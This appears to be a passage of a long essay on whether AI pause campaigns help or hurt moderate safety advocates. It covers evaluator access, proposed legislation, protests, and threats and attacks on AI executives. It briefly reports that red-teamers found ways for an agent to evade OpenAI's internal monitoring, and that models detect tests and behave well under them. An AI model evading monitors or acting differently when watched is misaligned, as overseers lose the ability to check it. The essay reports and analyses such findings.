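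But outside access had been growing before September. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They had deep access and tested the system as it stood on July 21, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. In its letter, the coalition also welcomed the companies' "recent voluntary commitments to transparency" a month before Anthropic's announcement.

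The companies also had practical reasons to want evaluators inside. Some of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models, which an outsider testing a finished product would never see. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a formal test is weaker evidence than it used to be. An evaluator who can watch how a company trains and uses its models is more likely to notice problems.

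The OpenAI test shows the value of this. The two researchers had real access and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since acted on their findings by extending monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

Pressure in general probably helped bring about the agreements, but it is much less clear that the demand for a halt did. Embedding six evaluators does not satisfy people who want Anthropic to stop, so the company could not have expected it to quiet them. It might have expected it to reassure legislators, customers and its own worried employees. Comparing companies could help identify the cause. Google and Meta signed the same accord and faced the same calls for a halt, so if politics was the main cause, they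 should be opening up in similar ways. If the main cause was events inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the other companies may not follow.

### Where the proposals stood in early December

Democrats won the midterms and will control Congress from January. According to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, more than half of voters had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. None of the main proposals had become law by early December:

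- **Sanders and Casar's bill** had long odds in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again.
- **The Senate draft** was still waiting for a bipartisan agreement when the talks stalled, and Democrats have since turned to what they can do next year. Cantwell has a framework of her own for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
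- **The coalition's demands** had produced no federal requirement for audits, though Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted outside evaluators voluntarily.

In November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to act quickly on AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, the senator who proposed the committee, had written to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Senator Chris Van Hollen on November 19 about the race for majority leader. In the letter, which Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026) released, he asked for strong third-party evaluation, clear rules to hold companies accountable and a select committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human help.

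That last request is the autumn's most interesting development for the theory of radical flanks. Hickenlooper put a ban on one kind of AI development in the same paragraph as outside evaluation, as though both belonged to one programme. Sanders and Casar had similarly listed the ability to modify its own functions among the traits that would make a system illegal. Their bill may have made a narrower ban easier to suggest, but Hickenlooper did not mention the bill. He cited experts' warnings of a catastrophe and told his colleagues that they had a two-year "audition" before the presidential election.

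Whatever its origin, the idea could help or hurt audits. Democrats might trade away the ban to win Republican support for evaluation, in which case the more extreme request would have helped. Or Republicans might treat the whole package as an attempt to stop AI, at a time when the parties' voters were already dividing over its pace. How Republicans see the package will matter a great deal. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most legislation needs 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans as well as Trump's signature.

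### Who is radical when company heads want to slow down?

In 2023, most of the people asking AI companies to slow down were outside those companies. By September 2026, the head of Anthropic was also asking for a slowdown, and Altman had told a television interviewer that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. The day before the interview, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Haines argued that a demand's radicalism depends on how legitimate outsiders think it is. If so, asking companies to slow down had become much less radical in three years.

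The sharper disagreement was now about who should decide whether companies slow down. Johnson did not mind if they did so by choice, but he would not let the government force them to. Casar answered this kind of argument by saying that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own appetite for risk. The coalition also wanted binding rules, so on this question it was closer to Casar than to the companies. A moderate who supports both compulsory audits and continued development can therefore look more radical than Amodei to one senator and less radical to another.

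Trump made a different distinction, counting the company heads as part of the problem. In the post that dismissed the danger as a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. If he holds the fear of extinction against everyone who expresses it, that association will hurt moderates whether or not anyone demands a halt, as it hurt the backers of SB 1047 with Lofgren.

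The company heads' change of position also makes the pause campaign's effect harder to isolate. A voter who came to support audits that autumn may have heard the case for caution from Amodei, Coxon or Sanders, and probably never saw a PauseAI march. The change of position also alters the theoretical prediction. As a slowdown becomes more respectable, a pause looks less extreme, so moderates can gain less from being compared with people who demand one. But a respectable demand is also a more credible threat, so companies and officials may have more reason to offer audits as an alternative.

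## Hunger strikes, threats and violence against AI companies

By late 2026, even some company heads were asking for a slowdown. Over the previous year or so, a few opponents of AI development had gone on hunger strike, broken the law or, allegedly, tried to kill someone. Most of the evidence that radicals hurt moderates concerns disruptive or violent tactics, so any serious harm to AI moderates should be easiest to find after these episodes.

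### Hunger strikes and civil disobedience

In 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. According to Transformer, they aimed their protests at companies rather than governments. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. A small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and he thought putting pressure on a company required coming back every day and "actually being annoying".

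PauseAI's ban on illegal activity doesn't rule out hunger strikes, though they are much more extreme than a march. There is no sign that the strikes helped or hurt moderates. The experiments on radical tactics are a poor guide here because they tested blockades, vandalism and violence, which inconvenience or frighten other people. Hunger strikers mostly hurt themselves, so they may not provoke the same hostility.

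Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, has also broken the law in protest. He and Sam Kirchner belonged to PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, told Fortune that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI therefore has its own radical flank, and it distanced itself from that flank earlier and more firmly than most moderates have distanced themselves from PauseAI.

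In early December 2025, the authorities jailed Reichstadter for allegedly ignoring a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. There is no report that police or courts acted against PauseAI or any moderate group because of what Stop AI did. Stop AI made national headlines that autumn without breaking the law, when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

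### The threat that locked down OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to kill people at several of the company's offices. No attack followed. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, and was still missing in April 2026.

Of the people accused of threats or violence against AI companies, Kirchner had the closest ties to a campaign group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and Stop AI says it removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute with Hall. If so, Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence was sincere, but a founder still allegedly threatened murder.

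New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act a month later, so the threat evidently did not make AI safety too politically risky for her to support.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying an anti-AI document that listed other executives and investors.

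Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that his public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel and might have helped him.

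ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), from July 8, is the latest detailed account of the case. Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it then. A judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Federal explosives and firearms charges were also pending. As of early December, there appears to be no published report of a verdict in either case.

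Moreno-Gama had used the online forums of both campaign groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usual after a ban, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them.

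Stop AI said that several months before the attack, he had introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when told it would. Both groups therefore had rules against violence and enforced them, but such rules can only remove someone from a forum. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising matters even more after such an attack because it gives people something else to do.

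Two days after the firebombing, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting him.

### How the safety movement responded

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute, which is PauseAI's largest single funder, all condemned the firebombing. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

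Others in AI safety argued that violence would backfire. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that the researcher David Krueger expected terrorism to discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that when people kill for a cause, leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

Soares expects violence to increase the stigma of siding with the movement, which is d in the earlier inequality. Violence could also lower p, the campaign's chance of growing, by scaring away people who might have joined, and both changes would hurt moderates.

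### Who got the blame

Some critics blamed people who had nothing to do with the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She named Yudkowsky, but her criticism would also apply to any moderate who warns of extinction, and to Altman, who once described AI as possibly "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

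Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause. But he also told Dawn, in *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, that calling such attackers "lone wolves" is inaccurate because they belong to online communities. Moreno-Gama used two campaign forums, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that either forum made him more violent.

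Federal officials blamed only Moreno-Gama, the man they charged, and did not name any campaign group when they announced the case. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that its purpose was to change public policy or coerce officials. Treating it as terrorism could lead investigators to examine the groups whose forums Moreno-Gama used more closely, but there is no report that they have.

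Altman mostly did not turn on the safety movement after the attack, though he had the best excuse to do so. According to Local News Matters, he said that criticism of AI came from "sincere concern" and that he welcomed debate, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". PauseAI complained that "a handful of commentators" were using the attack to make the whole movement look extremist. PauseAI had every reason to notice such accusations, so its estimate of "a handful" suggests that they were not widespread in the first days.

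### What moderates lost

No moderate group is reported to have lost a grant, a meeting or a vote because of the firebombing or the earlier threat. The documented harm was to the radicals. Elmore, who was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, had to spend part of her time answering questions about a man she didn't know. Some Stop AI members worried about being associated with him.

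This absence of reported losses is weaker evidence than it may seem. A foundation that quietly turns down an application, or an official who stops returning calls, rarely explains why in public. But several things that should have gone badly for moderates if the attack had discredited them went well:

- Annenberg's survey happened to span the attack, and support for more regulation did not fall between its two rounds.
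- OpenAI let METR and Redwood researchers test its agent monitoring as it stood in July, three months after the attack on its chief executive.
- Mainstream groups such as Consumer Reports still signed September's coalition letter alongside PauseAI's largest funder.

Support might have grown more without the attack, and the summer's incidents involving AI agents could have hidden some damage. But a large loss of trust should have shown up in at least one of these places.

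### Threats and company security

The firebombing was part of a wider rise in threats. In the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill one of its executives. He said he had come to warn them, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest.

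Companies were already spending heavily on protection before the attack on Altman. Anthropic paid $2.75 million to guard Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). Threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026, and a manager at a security firm told Dawn that demand from technology companies had clearly increased.

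Much of this hostility comes from sources other than fear of superintelligence. A few days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre, and a note under his doormat read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. AI companies would probably have needed more guards even if PauseAI had never existed.

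Ellis and colleagues also reported that executives were reconsidering how they talked about their products. The September calls for a slowdown suggest that fear had not made executives quieter about the dangers of AI. If it had, moderates would have lost some influential allies.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He relied partly on job advertisements and a 2025 podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. One manager said a monitoring service had given about an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. Anthropic's security staff then sent an executive by another route to a service entrance. Boguslaw called the company's attempts to predict incidents a "pre-crime" approach.

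Anthropic did not answer his questions. In July, it had told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. Its job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead* lists activism among the global threats to track, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. The advertisement also mentions a separate team that assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff.

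This is good evidence that Anthropic watches protests and treats activism as a possible security problem, but it is not evidence that the company keeps files on peaceful pause campaigners or confuses moderates with them. Anthropic probably would not have let METR staff work inside the company from October if it regarded outside safety groups as a threat. The April attack cannot explain all of the monitoring, because the podcast interview took place the year before.

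Anthropic has also reported users of its chatbot, Claude, to the authorities. In August, the San Francisco Standard reported that the company had told police about a man who had threatened Amodei in a chat, but had refused to show them the messages. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. Police found no dangerous materials.

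A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* warned that AI companies will face more pressure to over-report people as the companies become more disliked. If companies began reporting lawful protesters, people might be afraid to join even a moderate campaign. This is only a fear so far, since neither of these men is known to have belonged to a campaign group.

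### How this compares with research on violence

Research on earlier movements gives several predictions about how violence affects moderates. After the attack on Altman's home, the predicted harms were either small or impossible to measure.

| Prediction | Earlier example | What happened in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents use the violence to discredit moderates | Arson at American abortion clinics | Some commentators did; there is no report of officials doing so |
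| Authorities repress the wider movement | Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty | Prosecutors charged one man |
| Fewer people take part in peaceful protest | Campaigns with an armed flank | Nobody has published figures that would show this |
| Moderates gain if they disown the violence | The Austrian experiment on climate groups | Safety groups disowned it, but no poll has tested whether they gained |

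The mild reaction is not very surprising. The research is mostly about organised groups that chose violence and defended it, while the man accused here apparently acted for no organisation. Police caught him quickly, and his lawyers blamed psychosis. No campaign group defended the attack, and the AI groups promptly condemned it, so the authorities lacked the excuse that British police had for targeting animal rights moderates.

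The attack is therefore a weak test of how an organised violent flank would affect AI moderates. Kirchner's alleged threat comes closer, because he had helped found a campaign group, but no attack followed. If a leader of Stop AI had carried out the firebombing, Congress might have held hearings about the whole movement, and PauseAI's largest funder would have had to justify its support.

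## What advocates, companies and officials say about the effect

Few publicly documented cases show pause campaigns hurting moderates, but the people involved may know of others. Evaluators notice when a company stops answering them, and campaigners hear what legislators say in private. Several of the people involved have argued publicly about whether pause campaigns help.

### Elmore's case for outside pressure

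In 2023, Holly Elmore, who now heads PauseAI US, argued that AI safety had plenty of "inside game", or work within companies and governments, but almost no "outside game", or pressure on them from outside.

Elmore's model was animal advocacy. The Humane League asks meat companies to promise better conditions for animals. If they refuse, a more radical group such as Direct Action Everywhere might break into a farm and film what it finds, and that threat makes the promise the better option. Elmore also pointed out that a company under attack from one group can still work with another. The Good Food Institute was praising the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a lab-grown meat start-up while the Humane League campaigned against Tyson.

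Elmore applied this to evaluations. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had to worry that companies would refuse it access to their models. With enough outside pressure, Elmore wrote, the companies "might be begging ARC to evaluate their work" so that the public and the government would stop pressing them. Three years later Anthropic gave METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and OpenAI made a similar agreement. Her prediction has turned out better than most in this debate, but it was about outside pressure in general, and in the autumn of 2026 most of that pressure came from rogue AI agents, worried insiders and senators.

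People often told Elmore that campaigners would make companies and officials less willing to deal with anyone in AI safety. She replied that animal advocates rarely have this fear, and that radical vegans seem to make it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get a meeting. Her reply rests on her own experience, and the British police's treatment of moderate campaigners against animal testing is evidence against it. She also argued that as more people form their own opinions about AI, they are less likely to judge the whole subject by what one group does. This second argument is more persuasive, especially now that voters can hear about the danger from the head of Anthropic.

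Elmore considered politicisation the most serious risk. She feared that Donald Trump would call for a pause and his opponents would then turn against anything resembling one. Instead, Sanders took up the demand and Trump dismissed the danger, but the parties have still moved apart on how fast AI should develop. Elmore expected AI to become a political issue whatever campaigners did. She was raising money for her own salary when she wrote this, so describing the risk so plainly makes her more credible.

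### A legislator who agreed but wanted public support

PauseAI argues that pressure from voters may move politicians when expert briefings don't. In their 2026 article, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it and does nothing. No constituent has ever written to her about the subject, and acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting. They argue that a better briefing would not change her mind about acting, but six months of letters from voters might. They compare her to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, who would be blamed for a disappointing meal at an empty restaurant but not at a crowded one.

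PauseAI says it saw this happen at its Brussels conference in February 2026. In one passage, it writes that a member of the Parliament agreed with it but "could not act without public support". In another, it names her as Saskia Bricmont and makes the weaker claim that she asked for more public support. Both passages are PauseAI's account of what a guest said at its own event. Bricmont may have been describing a real constraint, or she may have been politely avoiding a commitment.

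Even if the story is true, it shows only that a legislator wants public support before backing a pause, not that a pause campaign helps pass an audit law. For that, PauseAI's supporters would also have to write to legislators in favour of audits, which many of them may consider far too weak.

Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about voters in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He says large majorities already want more careful development, but the issue isn't yet very important to them. He thinks politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning. If so, a campaign can be useful just by putting the warning on record, whatever remedy it asks for.

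Da Rui and Fournes mention that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong movement of voters behind it, which doesn't fit their theory. They reply that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to keep developing AI. That is true, but it also means that a movement would have to be far stronger to stop them. The article also asked for money, as PauseAI expected to run out in October 2026, so Da Rui and Fournes had a reason to believe that what was missing was a movement of voters, which they work to build.

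### Leicht on protesters and the message

Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, opposes building a mass movement for AI safety. Transformer quotes his warning that it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". The association could hurt moderates even if the protesters were sensible, because his warning is about how they are perceived.

He also expects such a movement to oversimplify the issue and "muddy the policy conversation" with proposals that are misguided or can't work. Moderates could not solve this by distancing themselves from protesters, because legislators would still hear the bad proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave the example of data centres' water use,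 on which the two sides struggle to agree.

To guard against both dangers, PauseAI requires its local groups to follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can take away their right to use the name. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI movements for Social Change Lab, thinks critics underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She told Transformer that some of them are "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public. But she takes the fear of polarisation more seriously, and she agrees that violence can tarnish a whole movement.

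A simpler message might also be harder to distort. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, proposes a membership group called Firebell in *Memo* (Grace, 2026). Members would endorse one short statement that AI poses a dire threat and that this is an emergency, then "make noise" by telling friends, writing to politicians or even ringing bells outside AI companies. Grace hopes that a single statement would limit drift and make the group easier to police, though she had not yet settled its wording when she published the memo in November 2026. A group that raises the alarm without naming a remedy can't be accused of proposing a bad law, but it leaves politicians and companies to choose the remedy.

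These rules can't control whom outsiders blame. After the firebombing of Altman's home, Elmore had to answer questions about a man she didn't know. Pause groups have even been confused with each other. When PauseAI asked for money in 2026, a critic objected that nobody could evaluate it without understanding what PauseAI US had done. A PauseAI staff member replied that the two were separate organisations, and admitted that people already found the similar names confusing. METR is much harder to mistake for PauseAI, but a busy official may not look closely enough to tell them apart.

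Leicht's warning about association has little support so far in the public record of grants, votes and access. His warning about the message is harder to test. In his November letter, Hickenlooper raised a possible ban on self-improving AI and also requested outside evaluation. Leicht might dislike that mixture, but Hickenlooper did not say he got the idea from campaigners.

### Shah on safety work done for show

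Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered Elmore in the same 2023 debate. He wanted a conditional pause, in which a company must stop when evaluations show that a model has become too dangerous, and may continue once it can show that it has dealt with the risk. He thought far more people would support this than a ban on anything beyond GPT-4. He also favoured persuading companies, researchers and policymakers directly, but opposed creating public pressure for a pause.

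Shah accepted that public pressure would get more work done, which he called a huge advantage, but he doubted that it would be the right work. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is technical and hard to explain. Most voters can't tell good research from bad, so a company under pressure would put its effort into whatever looks good to voters. At the extreme, compliance and public relations departments would replace its safety teams. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Shah believed that the best alignment research happened inside AI companies, so this danger alone was enough to turn him against public campaigns.

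He expected governments to make the same mistake, as he thought they had when they banned plastic straws. He also worried that when an issue excites the public, it becomes too controversial for legislators to compromise on.

Shah knew the argument that radicals and moderates can work like a bad cop and a good cop, but he thought it applied only when the right policy is fairly clear, which it isn't in alignment research. The argument fits audits better, because a law requiring a company to let outsiders test a model before release is fairly easy to write, unlike one requiring good research.

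Audits are also the best answer to Shah's main worry, because outsiders with real access can tell whether a safety measure works. METR and Redwood researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps, and OpenAI extended the monitoring. But this happened before public alarm peaked in September 2026. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House that month looks more like what Shah predicted.

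The Senate's record doesn't clearly support his fear of deadlock. Thune and Klobuchar's earlier legislation failed to become law when AI drew less public attention, and the effort stalled again after public alarm had revived it. Elmore replies that AI was always going to draw attention, and that if campaigners say nothing, the public will hear about it from the industry and from politicians with their own aims.

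Shah works for a company that PauseAI campaigns against, so he has an interest here too. He is also one of the few safety researchers to say openly that campaigners had put them off. His reaction depended on how they campaigned as well as on what they demanded. He found their efforts demoralising, partly because they made overconfident claims and used the attention they got to say that his work wasn't helping. He became more optimistic when they protested against Meta, after earlier targeting the companies he considered most careful, and when Elmore acknowledged objections to a pause.

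### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argues that moderate work is good for a person's judgement. Much of his work is persuading AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. The staff he talks to know the technology and their company well, so they notice when he gets something wrong. Radicals, he argues, need wide support, so they speak mostly to people who can't check the details. He thinks this gives them less reason to learn those details, such as how internal politics affects safety work at different companies. He also says they often seem to see the companies as "faceless bogeymen". He accepts that moderates may become too friendly with the companies.

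If Shlegeris is right, radicals will make more mistakes, and opponents can quote those mistakes against everyone who worries about AI. Radicals could hurt moderates in this way, though Shlegeris doesn't claim here that they do.

One reader replied that he had attacked a caricature, and that most thoughtful radicals see the companies much as he does. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning agreed. He said a recent campaign had accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific promises about testing, and that the organisers had considered how its staff would feel. Another reader suggested that someone who donates to PauseAI but still cares what well-informed people at Anthropic think of her could keep some of the benefits of working as a moderate.

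The volunteer conceded, however, that he had struggled to get a real two-way conversation with people at the leading companies. This is one person's account, but it is useful evidence because he had no reason to exaggerate. Redwood, meanwhile, had a researcher testing OpenAI's internal systems for three weeks. If the volunteer's experience is typical, company staff do distinguish campaigners from moderates, and the campaigners lose access.

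He also suggested that a radical flank prepares an audience for moderates to persuade. This made him worry less about doing harm if he turned out to be wrong, though it wasn't why he campaigned.

### Grace on involving the public

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Grace rejected the idea that getting the public involved is very dangerous. She wrote that some people treat the public like "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken, with highly unpredictable results.

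Two other opinions on her list make this one easier to accept. She thinks that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would very often do nothing worse than slow AI down. She also thinks that a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to hold off for an extremely long time. On those assumptions, a clumsy law that the public demanded would be a small harm to accept in order to avoid a catastrophe.

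This is a good answer to people who fear too much regulation, but Leicht and Shah also fear getting less safety. A campaign that turned audits into a partisan cause could leave America with no audit law, which Grace would consider a worse mistake than too much regulation. Safety could also suffer if a safety team spent its time on publicity. To answer them, she would need to show that public pressure rarely backfires. Governments became more interested in AI safety in the months after the 2023 pause letter, which supports her view. The widening gap between Democrats and Republicans in late 2026 is a reason for doubt, although campaigners did not cause most of it.

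Her comparison of the stakes also assumes that AI is extremely dangerous. It won't reassure officials who doubt that, and they are the ones moderates risk alienating.

### Weighing what companies, officials and researchers say

If pause campaigns discredit moderates, we would expect some company leaders, officials and researchers to talk about campaigners and moderates as one group. Some do, but their statements are easy to misread.

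Opponents of regulation have a reason to call everyone concerned about AI safety a "doomer", whether or not anybody is demanding a halt, because the word makes even an audit sound like panic. They would probably keep using it if PauseAI closed. It would be stronger evidence that pause campaigns affect how moderates are seen if the same official began describing evaluators differently after a large protest.

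People put off by pause campaigns may also say nothing publicly, such as a researcher who decides not to apply for a safety job. Confidential interviews could find some of these people, particularly if the interviewer asked about moderate groups before mentioning pause campaigns. Until then, the public record will over-represent people who like debating AI.

A statement below counts as "together" if it gives the same label or motive to people who want a halt and people who want research, tests or ordinary regulation, and as "apart" if it distinguishes between these demands.

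Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The movement has funded much moderate safety work, so the attack covers moderates too. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials dismiss the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies want rules that protect them from competitors.

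The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry and then resigned with the help of like-minded media experts, but he thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

Safety researchers made finer distinctions. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, says that safe development needs progress on safety, risk evaluation, and the ability to hold back development when necessary. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) distinguishes a crude plan, in which a company simply stops, from one in which it moves staff to alignment and product work and resumes training if nobody else pauses.

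| Speaker | What the speaker said | Moderates and pause campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration, according to Forlini | Effective altruism promotes AI "doom" | Together |
| Evan Zimmerman, head of Edge (2024) | Many supporters of SB 1047 see it as a way to slow AI down | Together |
| Goertzel | A "doomer" network stood behind Coxon's resignation | Together |
| Shah, Google DeepMind (2023) | Favours a conditional pause, opposes public pressure for one | Apart |
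| Carlsmith, Anthropic | Restraint is a separate need from safety research and evaluation | Apart |
| Irving, alignment researcher | Limited pauses are better than the crude version | Apart, though only between kinds of pause |
| President Trump (September 2026) | The danger is a hoax, and company heads' motives are suspect | Neither |
| David Sacks, according to Olson | The push for oversight is regulatory capture | Neither; links regulation to the companies |
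| Sam Altman, OpenAI (April 2026) | Critics have "sincere concern" but should calm their rhetoric and tactics | Neither |

Three statements treat the two groups as one, three distinguish them and three do neither. Nine statements that happened to attract attention can't show how common each view is. Classifying the statements also takes some judgement, especially when the target is effective altruism, which includes people from both groups.

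The three people who made distinctions all work on AI safety, however, so they have reason to care about differences that can look trivial from outside. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander supported a global pause but objected to a campaign urging companies to stop on their own and raise awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagreed with him at length but admitted that the practical differences were smaller than they first appeared. An official deciding whether to fund evaluations is unlikely to follow that argument.

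None of the three statements that lump the groups together mentions a protest or a pause organisation. Zimmerman came closest by complaining about the wish to slow AI down. The other two attack the belief that AI could be catastrophic and the network of people who hold it, as many opponents of SB 1047 did. Moderates who share that belief would face the same attack even if PauseAI did not exist.

Effective altruism now carries enough stigma that people avoid the name. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Dario Amodei denies any link to the movement, though others consider him a key figure in its early days. He might have other good reasons for denying it. But if association with a movement hurts even the head of a leading AI company, a small evaluator has more to fear from it.

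The technology critic Brian Merchant thinks AI will not exterminate humanity, but in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) he suggests that the idea may help strengthen the movement against big technology companies. That would help the wider opposition to AI, but not necessarily people who want better evaluations.

### When moderates look too close to the companies

Moderates can also lose credibility by being too friendly with the industry. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

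Anthropic's share sale sharpened the charge. Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale had created many new millionaires and billionaires who belong to the effective altruism movement or sympathise with it. People also move between the organisations that fund safety work and the AI companies. Carlsmith (2025), for instance, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a large funder of safety research to help shape the character of Anthropic's chatbot.

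The criticism also extends to evaluators. Olson reported that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free in their analysis, and take money from funders concerned with extinction. Anthropic has suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator for the industry. Sceptics say METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors. An evaluator that half the industry rejects can't set a common standard, so this is a more concrete threat to evaluations than anything the same officials and investors have said about protesters.

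Some critics, such as Matthew Petti in Reason, see no real difference between AI companies and the people who fear them. Petti argued that both believe superintelligence is coming, and that regulation inspired by this belief would leave the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. His criticism would still apply to moderates who disowned pause campaigners or company heads.

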